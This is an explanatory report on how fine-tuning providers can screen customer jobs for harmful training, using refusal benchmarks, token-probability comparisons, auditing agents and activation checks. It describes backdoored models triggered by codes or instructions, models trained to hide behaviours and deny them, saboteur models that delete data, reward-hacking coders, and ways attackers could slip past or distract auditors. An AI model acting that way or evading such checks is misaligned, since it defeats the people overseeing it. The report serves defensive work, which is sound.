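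### Customers who want an unusual character

Some customers want the traits that a provider would screen for. A game studio might fine-tune a model to play a cruel and deceitful villain, and well-written training data for that role should score high on the vectors for evil and dishonesty. An attacker could upload similar data and claim that it is dialogue for a game.

The projection difference would be high in both cases. It estimates how far the training will move the model, but it doesn't show whether the customer has a good reason for the change or whether the model will be cruel only within the game. The provider could ask the studio about its purpose and read the rows with the highest scores. It would have to train the model and test it to find out whether it also acts like the villain when a player asks for help with a refund.

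## Testing the fine-tuned model's answers

After training, the provider can test directly how a customer's file changed the model by asking the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions and comparing their answers. This works well for large changes that appear in many situations, but the result depends heavily on the questions and on how the provider grades the answers. Some models pass general tests but misbehave on prompts that resemble their training data, and some harmless models fail the general tests.

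### Asking both models the same questions

To test the shoe shop's assistant this way, the provider would follow four steps:

1. Choose a fixed list of questions, such as harmful requests that a safe model would refuse.
2. Send each question to the base model and the fine-tuned model, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Have a third model, the grader, score every answer against written rules.
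4. Count each model's bad answers and compare the result with a pass mark set in advance.

Researchers often use HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests (30 in each of 11 categories) from the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. In those experiments, GPT-4 graded each answer using the request, the usage policy and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that get the worst score.

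The second step matters because instructions alone can change the result. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8% with one system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) and 5.5% with another. A provider that tested the original and fine-tuned models under different system prompts could mistake such a gap for an effect of fine-tuning.

The pass mark can be a fixed limit or a limit on how much worse the model has become. A fixed limit is harder for some base models to meet than others. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave 1,840 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama Guard classified 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as unsafe before fine-tuning, but 27% of Qwen-3-4B's. A limit of 10% would reject the Qwen model even if fine-tuning had not changed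 it. A limit on the increase in unsafe answers avoids this problem, but the provider should measure the increase from its own original model. Otherwise a customer who trains in several rounds could make the model slightly worse each time and pass every test.

Testing a fine-tuned model can take only minutes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, reproduce OpenAI's log of one GPT-4o mini job. Training took about 42 minutes, and OpenAI then evaluated the model for 13 minutes before enabling it.

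### How many questions a test needs

A small difference between two models may be due to chance. Suppose both models answer the same n harmful requests, and the grader marks each answer safe or unsafe. Requests on which the two models get the same mark don't show which model is safer, so only the others count. If their share is d, the difference between the models' scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about √(d/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on testing video models, uses this to work out the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect:

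Δ ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n)

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5% when the models are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. If the two models get different marks on 10% of the requests, the results are:

| Number of requests | Smallest detectable drop in safe answers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 percentage points |
| 330 | 4.9 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 percentage points |
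| 7,850 | 1.0 percentage point |

With HEx-PHI's 330 requests, the provider would probably notice a fall from 97% safe answers to 92%, but it could easily miss a fall to 95%. Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many requests. Within a single HEx-PHI category, the provider could reliably detect only much larger drops, because each category has only 30 requests. Even if the fine-tuned model gave the unsafe answer in every disagreement with the original, the share of safe answers in a category would have to fall by about 26 points for the provider to be likely to notice.

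The provider can also ask each question several times, which averages out some of the randomness in the answers. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but repeats can remove at most two-thirds of it because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another of Miller's examples, in which extra answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

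Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, would also make results steadier. Miller advises against it because the model may behave differently at a lower temperature. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned Llama models complied with harmful requests more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, so a provider that tested only at zero could underestimate how often a model complies.

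Training also adds randomness. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%, although some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. A file that narrowly fails could therefore pass unchanged on a second attempt, so a provider should consider earlier failures.

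### Refusal tests and open questions

HEx-PHI, a refusal test, easily detects the crudest attacks. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, which would fail any sensible pass mark.

However, an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues graded the same answers separately for compliance with the request and for harmfulness. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate because some answers complied but were safe. For the smallest Llama model, the two rates often moved in opposite directions as training continued.

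Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data, which they took as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards. A provider that counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. But when the version trained on the Dolly dataset did comply, it sometimes produced threats and insults that the researchers had not seen from the base model.

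Fraser and colleagues also had trouble running the test. OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. Ten questions in the benchmark almost certainly triggered the flag, and the researchers had to leave them out. An honest customer who follows OpenAI's advice to run its own evaluations could have the same problem.

A model that lies to honest users may still refuse every request in HEx-PHI. Researchers look for such models by asking open-ended questions, like the eight from Betley and colleagues. These questions can reveal damage that checks of the data miss, as they did when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on false answers.

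The eight open questions would not reveal weakened refusals, because none of them asks for anything dangerous. None asks about late returns either, so an assistant that lied only about refunds could pass both kinds of test. Researchers often collect 100 answers to each question, but the resulting 800 answers are much less informative than answers to 800 different questions. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. They give a precise measure of the model's behaviour on those eight questions but little evidence about its behaviour on others. With a budget of 800 answers, a provider would usually learn more by asking 400 questions twice each.

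A fixed refusal test also does poorly against attackers who expect it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* gave an AI agent only the results of HEx-PHI and had it rate eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, 20 times each. The agent detected 19.4% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUROC of 0.761. Many of the harmful models looked fairly safe when given plainly worded requests.

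Qi and colleagues had already shown this in 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to respond to a trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it, compared with 1.8% for the original model. On 330 requests, the rates without the trigger amount to about 14 harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and six from the original. An increase of eight is about the smallest that a test of this size can reliably detect, even if the fine-tuned model also answered harmfully every request that the original did.

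### Models that misbehave on familiar prompts

A model can also learn, without anyone intending it, to misbehave only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment, and all three reduced or eliminated bad behaviour on the standard open questions. But when they changed the questions to resemble the training data, the models again gave harmful advice, lied or endorsed extreme views. They call this conditional misalignment.

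Misaligned answers could be much more common on prompts that resembled the training data than on the standard questions. In one experiment, the rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. On prompts resembling the training data, the rates for one version of the dataset were 22.3% and 31.2%. In other cases, misaligned answers were rare even on such prompts. One GPT-4o model gave them only 0.41% of the time, and all the substantial misalignment was on two of the eight questions. That model's results on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also showed no meaningful change.

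Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts the model's behaviour in general and also teaches it to behave differently when it sees features of the training data. The remedies reduced the general shift but didn't fully remove the response to those features. A low misalignment score on general questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in the setting it was trained for, which is often where customers will use it.

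The researchers point out that someone who hasn't seen the training data is unlikely to guess which features matter. A provider has the data, so it could add a second version of each general question that uses the customer's own system prompt, format and subject. For the shoe shop, this might mean asking the open questions as messages in a help chat, after the shop's usual instructions. The base model should answer both versions too, to check whether the new wording alone causes bad answers.

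If a file contains several kinds of data, each kind needs its own version of the test. Every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, as with OpenAI's 13 categories. The provider could use a stricter limit for each comparison, but would then need more questions to detect the same drop. It should also look at results for individual questions, because an average can hide a serious failure on one or two of them.

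The test should also match how people will use the model. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model carried out tasks. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, the provider should test it on simulated refunds as well as in conversation.

Even a test based on the file can miss unwanted behaviour. In one of the experiments, prompts that shared only a few words with the training data, or that meant the opposite, triggered the behaviour. A provider can't list every such prompt in advance, but an AI agent that reads the data could choose further tests as it goes.

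### Comparing token probabilities across tasks

Some planted behaviour appears only when the model does a particular task. For example, a contractor might tamper with the shop's file so that the assistant praises one brand of polish whenever it writes about cleaning shoes. Refusal tests and general questions would probably miss this. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a method for finding such behaviour without the training data or any knowledge of the task or the planted content.

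The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. The researchers used 141 candidate tasks with up to 30 prompts each. For each prompt, the base model writes up to 64 tokens of an answer. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the method compares the probabilities they give to the next token. If these probabilities are p for the base model and q for the fine-tuned model, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

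JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over all possible next tokens. If there were only two, and the base model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the fine-tuned model gave each 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.10. It is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and can't exceed 0.69. The method averages the divergence over all positions and prompts for each task, and the three tasks with the highest averages go on to the second stage.

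A high average may only mean that the customer trained the model on that task, so the second stage looks at what the models write. It collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks, then searches for phrases of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but appear in none of the base model's. If a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers on a task (54 of 90), the method flags the model and reports the task and the phrase.

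Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with planted content. It flagged the model and named the right task in 56 cases. In many of the others, the tampering had barely worked. In 53 of the models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the method correctly reported 45 of these models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. It named the right task for 61 of 108 Qwen models.

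The comparison with the base model is essential. When the researchers gave the second stage the right task but removed this comparison, it detected 107 of the 108 models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. The first stage also helps. Without it, the method had to search all 141 tasks, flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, and named the right task for only 16 of the 108.

The method makes several assumptions, and a provider can easily meet the first two:

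- **Access to the base model.** The provider owns or hosts it.
- **Token probabilities.** The five most likely tokens at each position are enough for the first stage, together with the combined probability of all the rest.
- **A list that includes the affected task.** When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean.
- **Repeated wording.** The planted content has to recur in the same words, so the method isn't designed to find a general change in character or weaker refusals.

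The main difficulty is compiling a complete list of tasks to check. The researchers assumed that the auditor couldn't see the training data, but a provider can see it and could add tasks from the customer's file. Even with a complete list, the method is less reliable when a model has been trained on many different tasks. In a set of 12 models, it named the right task for eight when the harmless data covered 20 of the listed tasks, but for at most two when the data covered 40 or 100. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to eight, but required 3.3 times as much answer generation. In another experiment, a shortlist of ten also led the method to flag three of eight clean models.

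The results depended on the wording of the test prompts, as with conditional misalignment. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the planted content appeared less often, and the number of correct reports on the 108 Llama models fell from 55 to 34.

One false alarm among 30 clean models is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The false alarm came from the phrase "make sure", which the model kept using when it summarized dialogues, a task in its training data. The method could also flag the thirty-day rule as planted content if the shop's honest assistant mentions it in most replies about returns and the base model never does. The provider would then have to check the phrase against the file and perhaps ask the shop.

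### False alarms from ordinary fine-tuning

A grader can also misjudge a model whose fine-tuning was harmless. One of the harmless models in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* was trained on Kashmiri, a language with relatively little training text available. It occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, but its answers were not particularly helpful or coherent. A grader that checks only for refusals would count these answers as failures. The provider should also check whether an answer would help someone do harm, which may require a human reader for a language like Kashmiri.

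Training on very short answers causes a similar problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the models learned to reply with a single letter. Some then did the same when they received a harmful request. Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe:

| Model | Correct science answers, before and after | Answers judged unsafe, before and after |
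|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 78% and 87% | 27% and 49% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86% and 91% | 7% and 36% |

A customer who looked only at the science scores would be pleased with both models, but a provider using Llama Guard would probably reject them. If the shoe shop trained a second model to sort emails into "returns" and "delivery", that model could fail for the same reason.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, or how surprising a text is to another language model, alongside safety. High perplexity suggests that an answer is incoherent and that the grader's verdict may be unreliable. They also suggest rewriting the test questions in the format the model was trained to use. A provider could treat incoherent answers as inconclusive and examine the model further. It could also set its pass mark by testing harmless models fine-tuned on similar formats to see how much scores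 change when nothing is wrong.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of benchmark can reverse the verdict on its safety. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked clearly safer than its base model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another, with the same grader. A provider that used only one set could wrongly pass or fail this model. Using several sets makes the verdict depend less on any one of them, but the provider must decide in advance how to combine the results.

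Fine-tuning on a harmless file can still make a model less safe. Training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a test that flagged the resulting model would have flagged it correctly. If the shop's polite replies had the same effect, the provider would have good reason to withhold the assistant, but no reason to treat the shop as an attacker.

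## Auditing agents that read the data and question the model

An auditing agent is an AI model with tools that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. It can read the customer's file, guess what the file might have taught the model, and write its own questions to test that guess. In the main study of this approach, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, the agent with all its tools flagged harmful models in 56.2% of audits at a false positive rate of 1%. But that 1% was one audit out of 100, which is too small a sample to reliably estimate how many honest customers such an agent would stop.

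### How an audit works

Egler, Schulman and Carlini used Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as their auditing agent, with no extra training. They avoided the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some weapons topics and coded text. Any provider that audits this way needs a model that will write harmful requests and read the answers.

The agent could have up to six tools:

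- It can read the customer's file, one row at a time.
- It can order a summary of the whole file. A smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, goes through the file 100 rows at a time and copies out suspicious rows in full, and a second copy of Haiku condenses the results.
- It can put the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers.
- It can run HEx-PHI, the fixed set of harmful requests.
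- It can run an adapted version of HEx-PHI, with instructions taken from the customer's file or with every request reworded to match the file.
- It can write and run computer code, for example to decode an answer.

The agent decides which tools to use, in what order, and when it has enough evidence to stop. In an audit of the shoe shop's assistant, it might read a dozen rows, ask both models about a late return, and then ask both for help with a crime.

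The agent finishes by giving the model a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means that the model behaved well throughout, 5 or 6 means that it gave some worrying answers in particular situations, and 9 or 10 means that it failed severely and systematically. The researchers instruct the agent to consider whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers would be of practical use, and whether it gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's published categories cover this last behavior well. The researchers kept the instructions general to avoid hinting at particular attacks.

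### Eight harmful models and five harmless ones

The researchers trained 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight of them harmful. Two of the eight answered dangerous requests when given particular instructions, and two did so when the request was encoded. One wrote insecure code, and another wrote it only after a trigger. The seventh was trained on the output of a misaligned teacher model (subliminal learning), and the eighth on an otherwise ordinary file in which 1% of the rows were adversarial. Each adversarial row looked harmless by itself, and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the files.

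The five harmless models were chosen to include difficult cases. Two were trained on Alpaca and HelpSteer, the public collections of ordinary requests and answers. The others were trained on Kashmiri text, on protein sequences and the diseases associated with them, and on the educational version of the insecure code. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

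The researchers published extracts from one audit report on each model, with these scores:

| Score | Harmful models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Both with special instructions, both with codes, the trigger, the 1% mixture | None |
| 8 | Insecure code | None |
| 6 | Subliminal learning | Protein data, educational insecure code |
| 4 | None | Kashmiri |
| 3 | None | HelpSteer |
| 2 | None | Alpaca |

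A threshold of 9 would catch six of the eight harmful models here without a false alarm. Catching all eight would require lowering the threshold to 6, which would also flag two of the five harmless models. The researchers chose these reports as illustrations, and other audits of the same models had different results. Across all 160 audits of harmful models with the full set of tools, a threshold of 9 caught the model 56.2% of the time.

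### Questions that come from the file

When the agent could only question the two models, its detection rate was just 1.4% at a false positive rate of 1%, because it had nothing to guide its questions. The detection rate was 19.4% using only a fixed benchmark and 23.1% when the agent only read the data.

The two sources of evidence are more useful together, because the file shows how someone might bring out the behaviour. In several of the published reports, the agent ran the benchmark once in its ordinary form and once in a form adapted to the file. The table gives the share of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model:

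| What the model had learned from | Ordinary form | Adapted to the file |
|---|---|---|
| First set of special instructions | 10% | 84% |
| Second set of special instructions | 0.7% | 31% |
| 1% adversarial rows | 2% | 51% |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 6% | 40% |
| One of the two codes | 14% | 35% |

Three of these models would be hard to distinguish from a harmless one on the ordinary benchmark. The model trained on Alpaca gave harmful answers to 7% of the requests, more than the models with the trigger and the 1% mixture did.

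In some audits, the agent also ran the adapted benchmark on the base model. With the instructions from the mixed file, the base model gave harmful answers 5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 51%, so the training, not the instructions, caused most of the harmful answers.

For the two models trained to use codes, the agent learned the code from a few training examples, wrote a harmful request in it and decoded the reply. The researchers think models have gained this ability since 2024, when other researchers first described these attacks. One code was harder for the agent to use because it required tracking word order over long passages, and the agent caught that model less often.

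Reading rows one at a time works poorly when few of them are bad. A basic audit lasts about 24 turns, so the agent can look at perhaps 20 rows. If a contractor had planted ten bad rows among the shop's 2,000, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The summary tool exists for this reason, and it allowed the agent to catch the model trained on the 1% mixture. But it depends on a small model recognising a suspicious row in a batch of 100, and it can't help much when no row is suspicious.

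Subliminal learning was the hardest kind to detect, since the file contained nothing about the trait. When the agent did give that model a high score, it had often become suspicious of the prompts' format and then obtained harmful answers by imitating it. In the published report, the agent's score of 6 was closer to the truth than its reasoning. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers slightly less often than its base model on the ordinary benchmark (4% against 5%), and the agent acknowledged that the base model shared some of the weakness it had found.

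### Why more tools did not always help

The full results show how the detection rate changed with the tools and with the false positive rate that a provider accepts:

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
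| Data, questions, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools (the previous row plus running code) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

An agent that could both read the data and question the models did slightly worse than one that could only read the data. Extra tools raised the scores of harmful models, but also of some harmless ones, because an agent with better tools finds more faults in any model. In one audit, the agent sent a disguised harmful request to the base model, which refused, and to the model trained on Alpaca, which answered.

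It is debatable whether that was a mistake. Training on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals, so the agent had found real damage in a model that the researchers had labelled harmless. The model trained on protein data answered questions about biological weapons that its base model refused, as long as the questions resembled its training data. The agent also flagged that model's short, confident statements about disease as medical misinformation. A single score can't distinguish malicious fine-tuning from accidental damage, and the researchers acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers even from a benign model.

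The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the agent could run code. They have the same AUROC and nearly the same detection rate at 5%, but at 1% one set of tools catches 4.2% and the other 56.2%. Running code helps with coded text, but it's unlikely to explain a gap that almost vanishes at a slightly looser threshold. A few harmless audits with very high scores would explain it better. The ranking of the tool sets at 1% is therefore much less certain than the decimals suggest.

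Accepting more false alarms wouldn't solve the problem. Even at a false positive rate of 5%, no set of tools detected the harmful model in much more than 60% of audits.

### Ten audits and a final one

Two audits of the same model can reach different conclusions, partly because an agent may fixate on the first odd thing it sees. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described this problem in July 2025. In its tests, a single agent uncovered the hidden goal of a specially trained model 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings.

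Egler, Schulman and Carlini adapted the idea to fine-tuning jobs. Ten agents each audited the job, and an eleventh received their conclusions and could read their full records. The eleventh had to investigate further before giving the final score, and if the ten disagreed, it had to gather enough evidence to justify its own conclusion. With only the data and the questions as tools, these combined audits detected 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. At a false positive rate of 1%, combined audits detected 50.7% and single audits 20.3%.

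The gain was largest at the strictest threshold. This would make sense if single audits occasionally give a harmless model an extreme score, because the eleventh agent can compare that score with nine more typical ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the improvement was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%.

A basic audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the researchers' average fine-tuning job cost $120. A combined audit would then cost at least $11 or so, about 9% of the average job's cost. The agent with all tools costs more than the basic one because it also runs the benchmark and summarises the file. Audits are also more expensive relative to small jobs. Training on ten harmful examples once cost less than $0.20, so even the cheapest audit would have cost five times as much.

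### One false alarm out of a hundred

The headline result depends on the score of a single audit. With all tools, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models (56.2%) and one of the 100 audits of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10 would have removed that false positive, but only ten audits of harmful models (6.2%) scored that high. If the one flagged audit of a harmless model had scored 8 instead, the agent would have detected 56.2% with no false positives. A second score of 9 for a harmless model would have made a threshold of 10 necessary to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, reducing detection to 6.2%.

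If the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate. But there were only five models, each audited 20 times. A provider wants to know how often the next honest customer's job would be flagged, and for that the sample size is closer to five than to 100. Even if none of five randomly chosen honest jobs ever set off an alarm, up to 45% of all honest jobs might still do so (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

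The five weren't a random sample either. A provider's real customers probably submit more files like the shoe shop's and fewer about security flaws or proteins, so the false positive rate in practice could be lower than in the experiment. It could also be higher, if the agent regularly flags some common type of file that the researchers didn't include.

The 56.2% detection rate has similar problems. The researchers chose the threshold using the same audits they used to measure the rate, and 56.2% is the best of nine results at that false positive rate. All eight attacks also came from published work, which may have been in the auditor's training data. The researchers suspect this for the model with the trigger, which received some of the highest average scores. The auditor wouldn't have that advantage against a new method. The rate is also an average across eight kinds of attack with very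 different results, and an attacker wouldn't choose among them at random.

A better test would audit hundreds of different harmless jobs once or twice each and fix the threshold in advance on a separate set. A basic audit costs only about $1, but training 300 models at $120 each would cost $36,000. A provider could avoid most of that cost by auditing jobs its customers have already paid for, although people would need to check which were harmless.

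### Ten harmful jobs in ten thousand

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, and the agent performs as it did in the experiment. It would flag about six of the harmful jobs (56.2% of ten) and about 100 of the harmless ones (1% of 9,990). About one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful, and about four harmful jobs would pass.

Automatic rejection would therefore turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. But the audit is useful for deciding which jobs a person should review. One in 1,000 of all jobs is harmful, compared with more than one in 20 of the flagged jobs. The audit also reduces the reviewer's work from an unmanageable 10,000 files to a manageable 106.

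The estimate of 100 false alarms is very uncertain. Given the confidence interval for the false positive rate, the number could be anywhere from three to more than 500. Combined audits might do better, since they would catch about five of the ten harmful jobs and produced no false alarms in the experiment. If that result also came from 100 audits of harmless models, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 300 false alarms.

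Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try again. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of catching a harmful job, an attacker who submitted three times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. Taking earlier audits of the same file into account would prevent much of this increase.

An attacker might also target the auditing agent with data that it can't interpret or that distracts it from the harmful part. The researchers tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

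### Newer agents and tools

The choice of auditor model affects both kinds of error. When Egler, Schulman and Carlini replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's o3 in an auditor that used only the data and questions, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.3% to 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, gave low scores to harmless models but couldn't get the harmful ones to show their behaviour. All three auditor models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with a 2026 model. A stronger auditor would probably decipher codes and write test questions better, but it might also find more ways to make harmless models misbehave, so its advantage at a 1% false positive rate is hard to guess.

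The closest successor is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or secretly favouring one country's interests, and was trained not to admit it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

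The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when its only tool was ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. That tool had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and a helper model wrote a varied set of texts for this. Without the helper, the tool was no better than ordinary conversation.

Sheshadri and colleagues investigated why good tools often failed to help, and their findings may also explain some of the odd results in the earlier study. Agents neglected tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a helper, they never used it. Other tools distracted them. Agents that had read summaries of earlier test conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and often pursued ideas from the summaries that led nowhere. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence they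 saw, for instance by interpreting a model's growing enthusiasm as flattery.

These results only partly apply to fine-tuning services. The agent never saw the training data, which had been the most useful single tool in the earlier study. *AuditBench* has no harmless models, so it can't measure false positives. A provider also has to make one decision about a job rather than offer ten guesses. The tool with the helper did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. A fine-tuning service usually trains on example conversations, like the shop's, and the gains were modest on models trained that way. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for the hardest group of those models.

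In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a different tool, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They first made several hundred versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single add-on to make every version state its own behaviour when asked. A provider could attach the same add-on to any customer's model built on that base and ask the model what is unusual about itself.

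With this tool, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be very small. In a second test, closer to the problem a provider faces, the researchers trained nine models to answer harmful requests in a code while behaving normally otherwise. The add-on had not been trained on anything like these models. It led to a correct description of the behaviour in 57.8% of all attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The descriptions mentioned the willingness to help with harmful requests but not the code.

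False positives are again the weak point. The add-on tends to falsely report behaviours when a model has none of those it can recognise, and when the researchers attached it to the unmodified base model, many of its reports were false. In a screening system where 999 of every 1,000 jobs are harmless, an agent would spend nearly all its time on such reports. The tool could still provide leads for the agent to check against the file and the model's answers. Creating one is expensive, and a provider would need one for each base model, but using it on each new job costs little.

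*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model has a suspected hidden behaviour. The auditor trains between 3% and 25% of the model's weights to produce the behaviour. A model that already has it tends to learn it in fewer steps than one without it. An auditing agent could read the customer's file for behaviours to suspect, then run the test on a copy of the fine-tuned model and compare the result with the base model's. Like a persona vector, the test requires someone to name the behaviour first.

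### What a human reviewer could add

A person can notice evidence that an agent finds but doesn't convey in its summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with five versions of a Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent held thousands of test conversations and produced scores and a summary report for each model. One researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

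The agent's scores and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also caught the other two committing sabotage and had usually flagged those conversations correctly, but averaging hid them among many others, most of which showed milder faults. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A provider could do the same by sending its reviewers the worst exchange from each audit along with the overall score. Reviewers might then catch some of the harmful jobs that a threshold of 9 lets through.

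The experiment was easier than screening customers in some ways, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did and the reviewer was an expert who does the same work on Anthropic's new models. But even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The result shows that human review can help, but one reviewer and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate.

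Two hours for five models is 24 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing the 106 flagged jobs in the example would take about 42 hours, roughly a week's work for one person. Reviewing all 10,000 jobs would take 4,000 hours, so the provider would have to rely on short extracts or random samples for the unflagged jobs.

Reviewers would also need to check the agent's facts. Its report on the HelpSteer model mentions four harmful answers "out of 172 test cases", but HEx-PHI has 330 requests. The agent may have derived the total from the 2.33% rate in the same report, since four divided by 2.33% is about 172. The error didn't affect that model's low score, but a customer rejected on the basis of such a report could fairly object.

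Some questions need information that the agent doesn't have. A reviewer could ask the protein researchers what their model is for, or ask the shoe shop who wrote its chat logs.

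## Looking for harmful training inside the model

A provider can read a fine-tuned model's weights and activations, while customers and outside testers see only its output. Researchers have used weights and activations to detect models whose training data included a small share of harmful examples, and disguised requests that OpenAI's moderation classifier almost always missed. Most of the results come from small or medium-sized open models, and the methods do much worse on kinds of harm for which the provider has no examples.

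### What the provider can compare

The provider has the weights from before and after training. Subtracting each old value from the new one gives the weight update, a complete record of what the training changed. A check based on the update doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right test questions. But the update for a large model can contain billions of numbers, and none of them is labeled as harmful or harmless.

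To compare activations, the provider runs the same prompt through the base model and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The result depends on the prompt, but it can show a change that hasn't yet affected the answers. Wang and colleagues saw this when they mixed correct and incorrect answers in GPT-4o's training data. The "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active once 5% of the answers were wrong, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which also scored 0%.

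Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. They had found this one by studying models they already knew were misaligned, but a provider screening a new job wouldn't know whether the model was misaligned. However, when they ranked the features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most, out of 2.1 million. A reviewer could read 100 descriptions, but would then have to work out which ones mattered.

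### How a sparse autoencoder works

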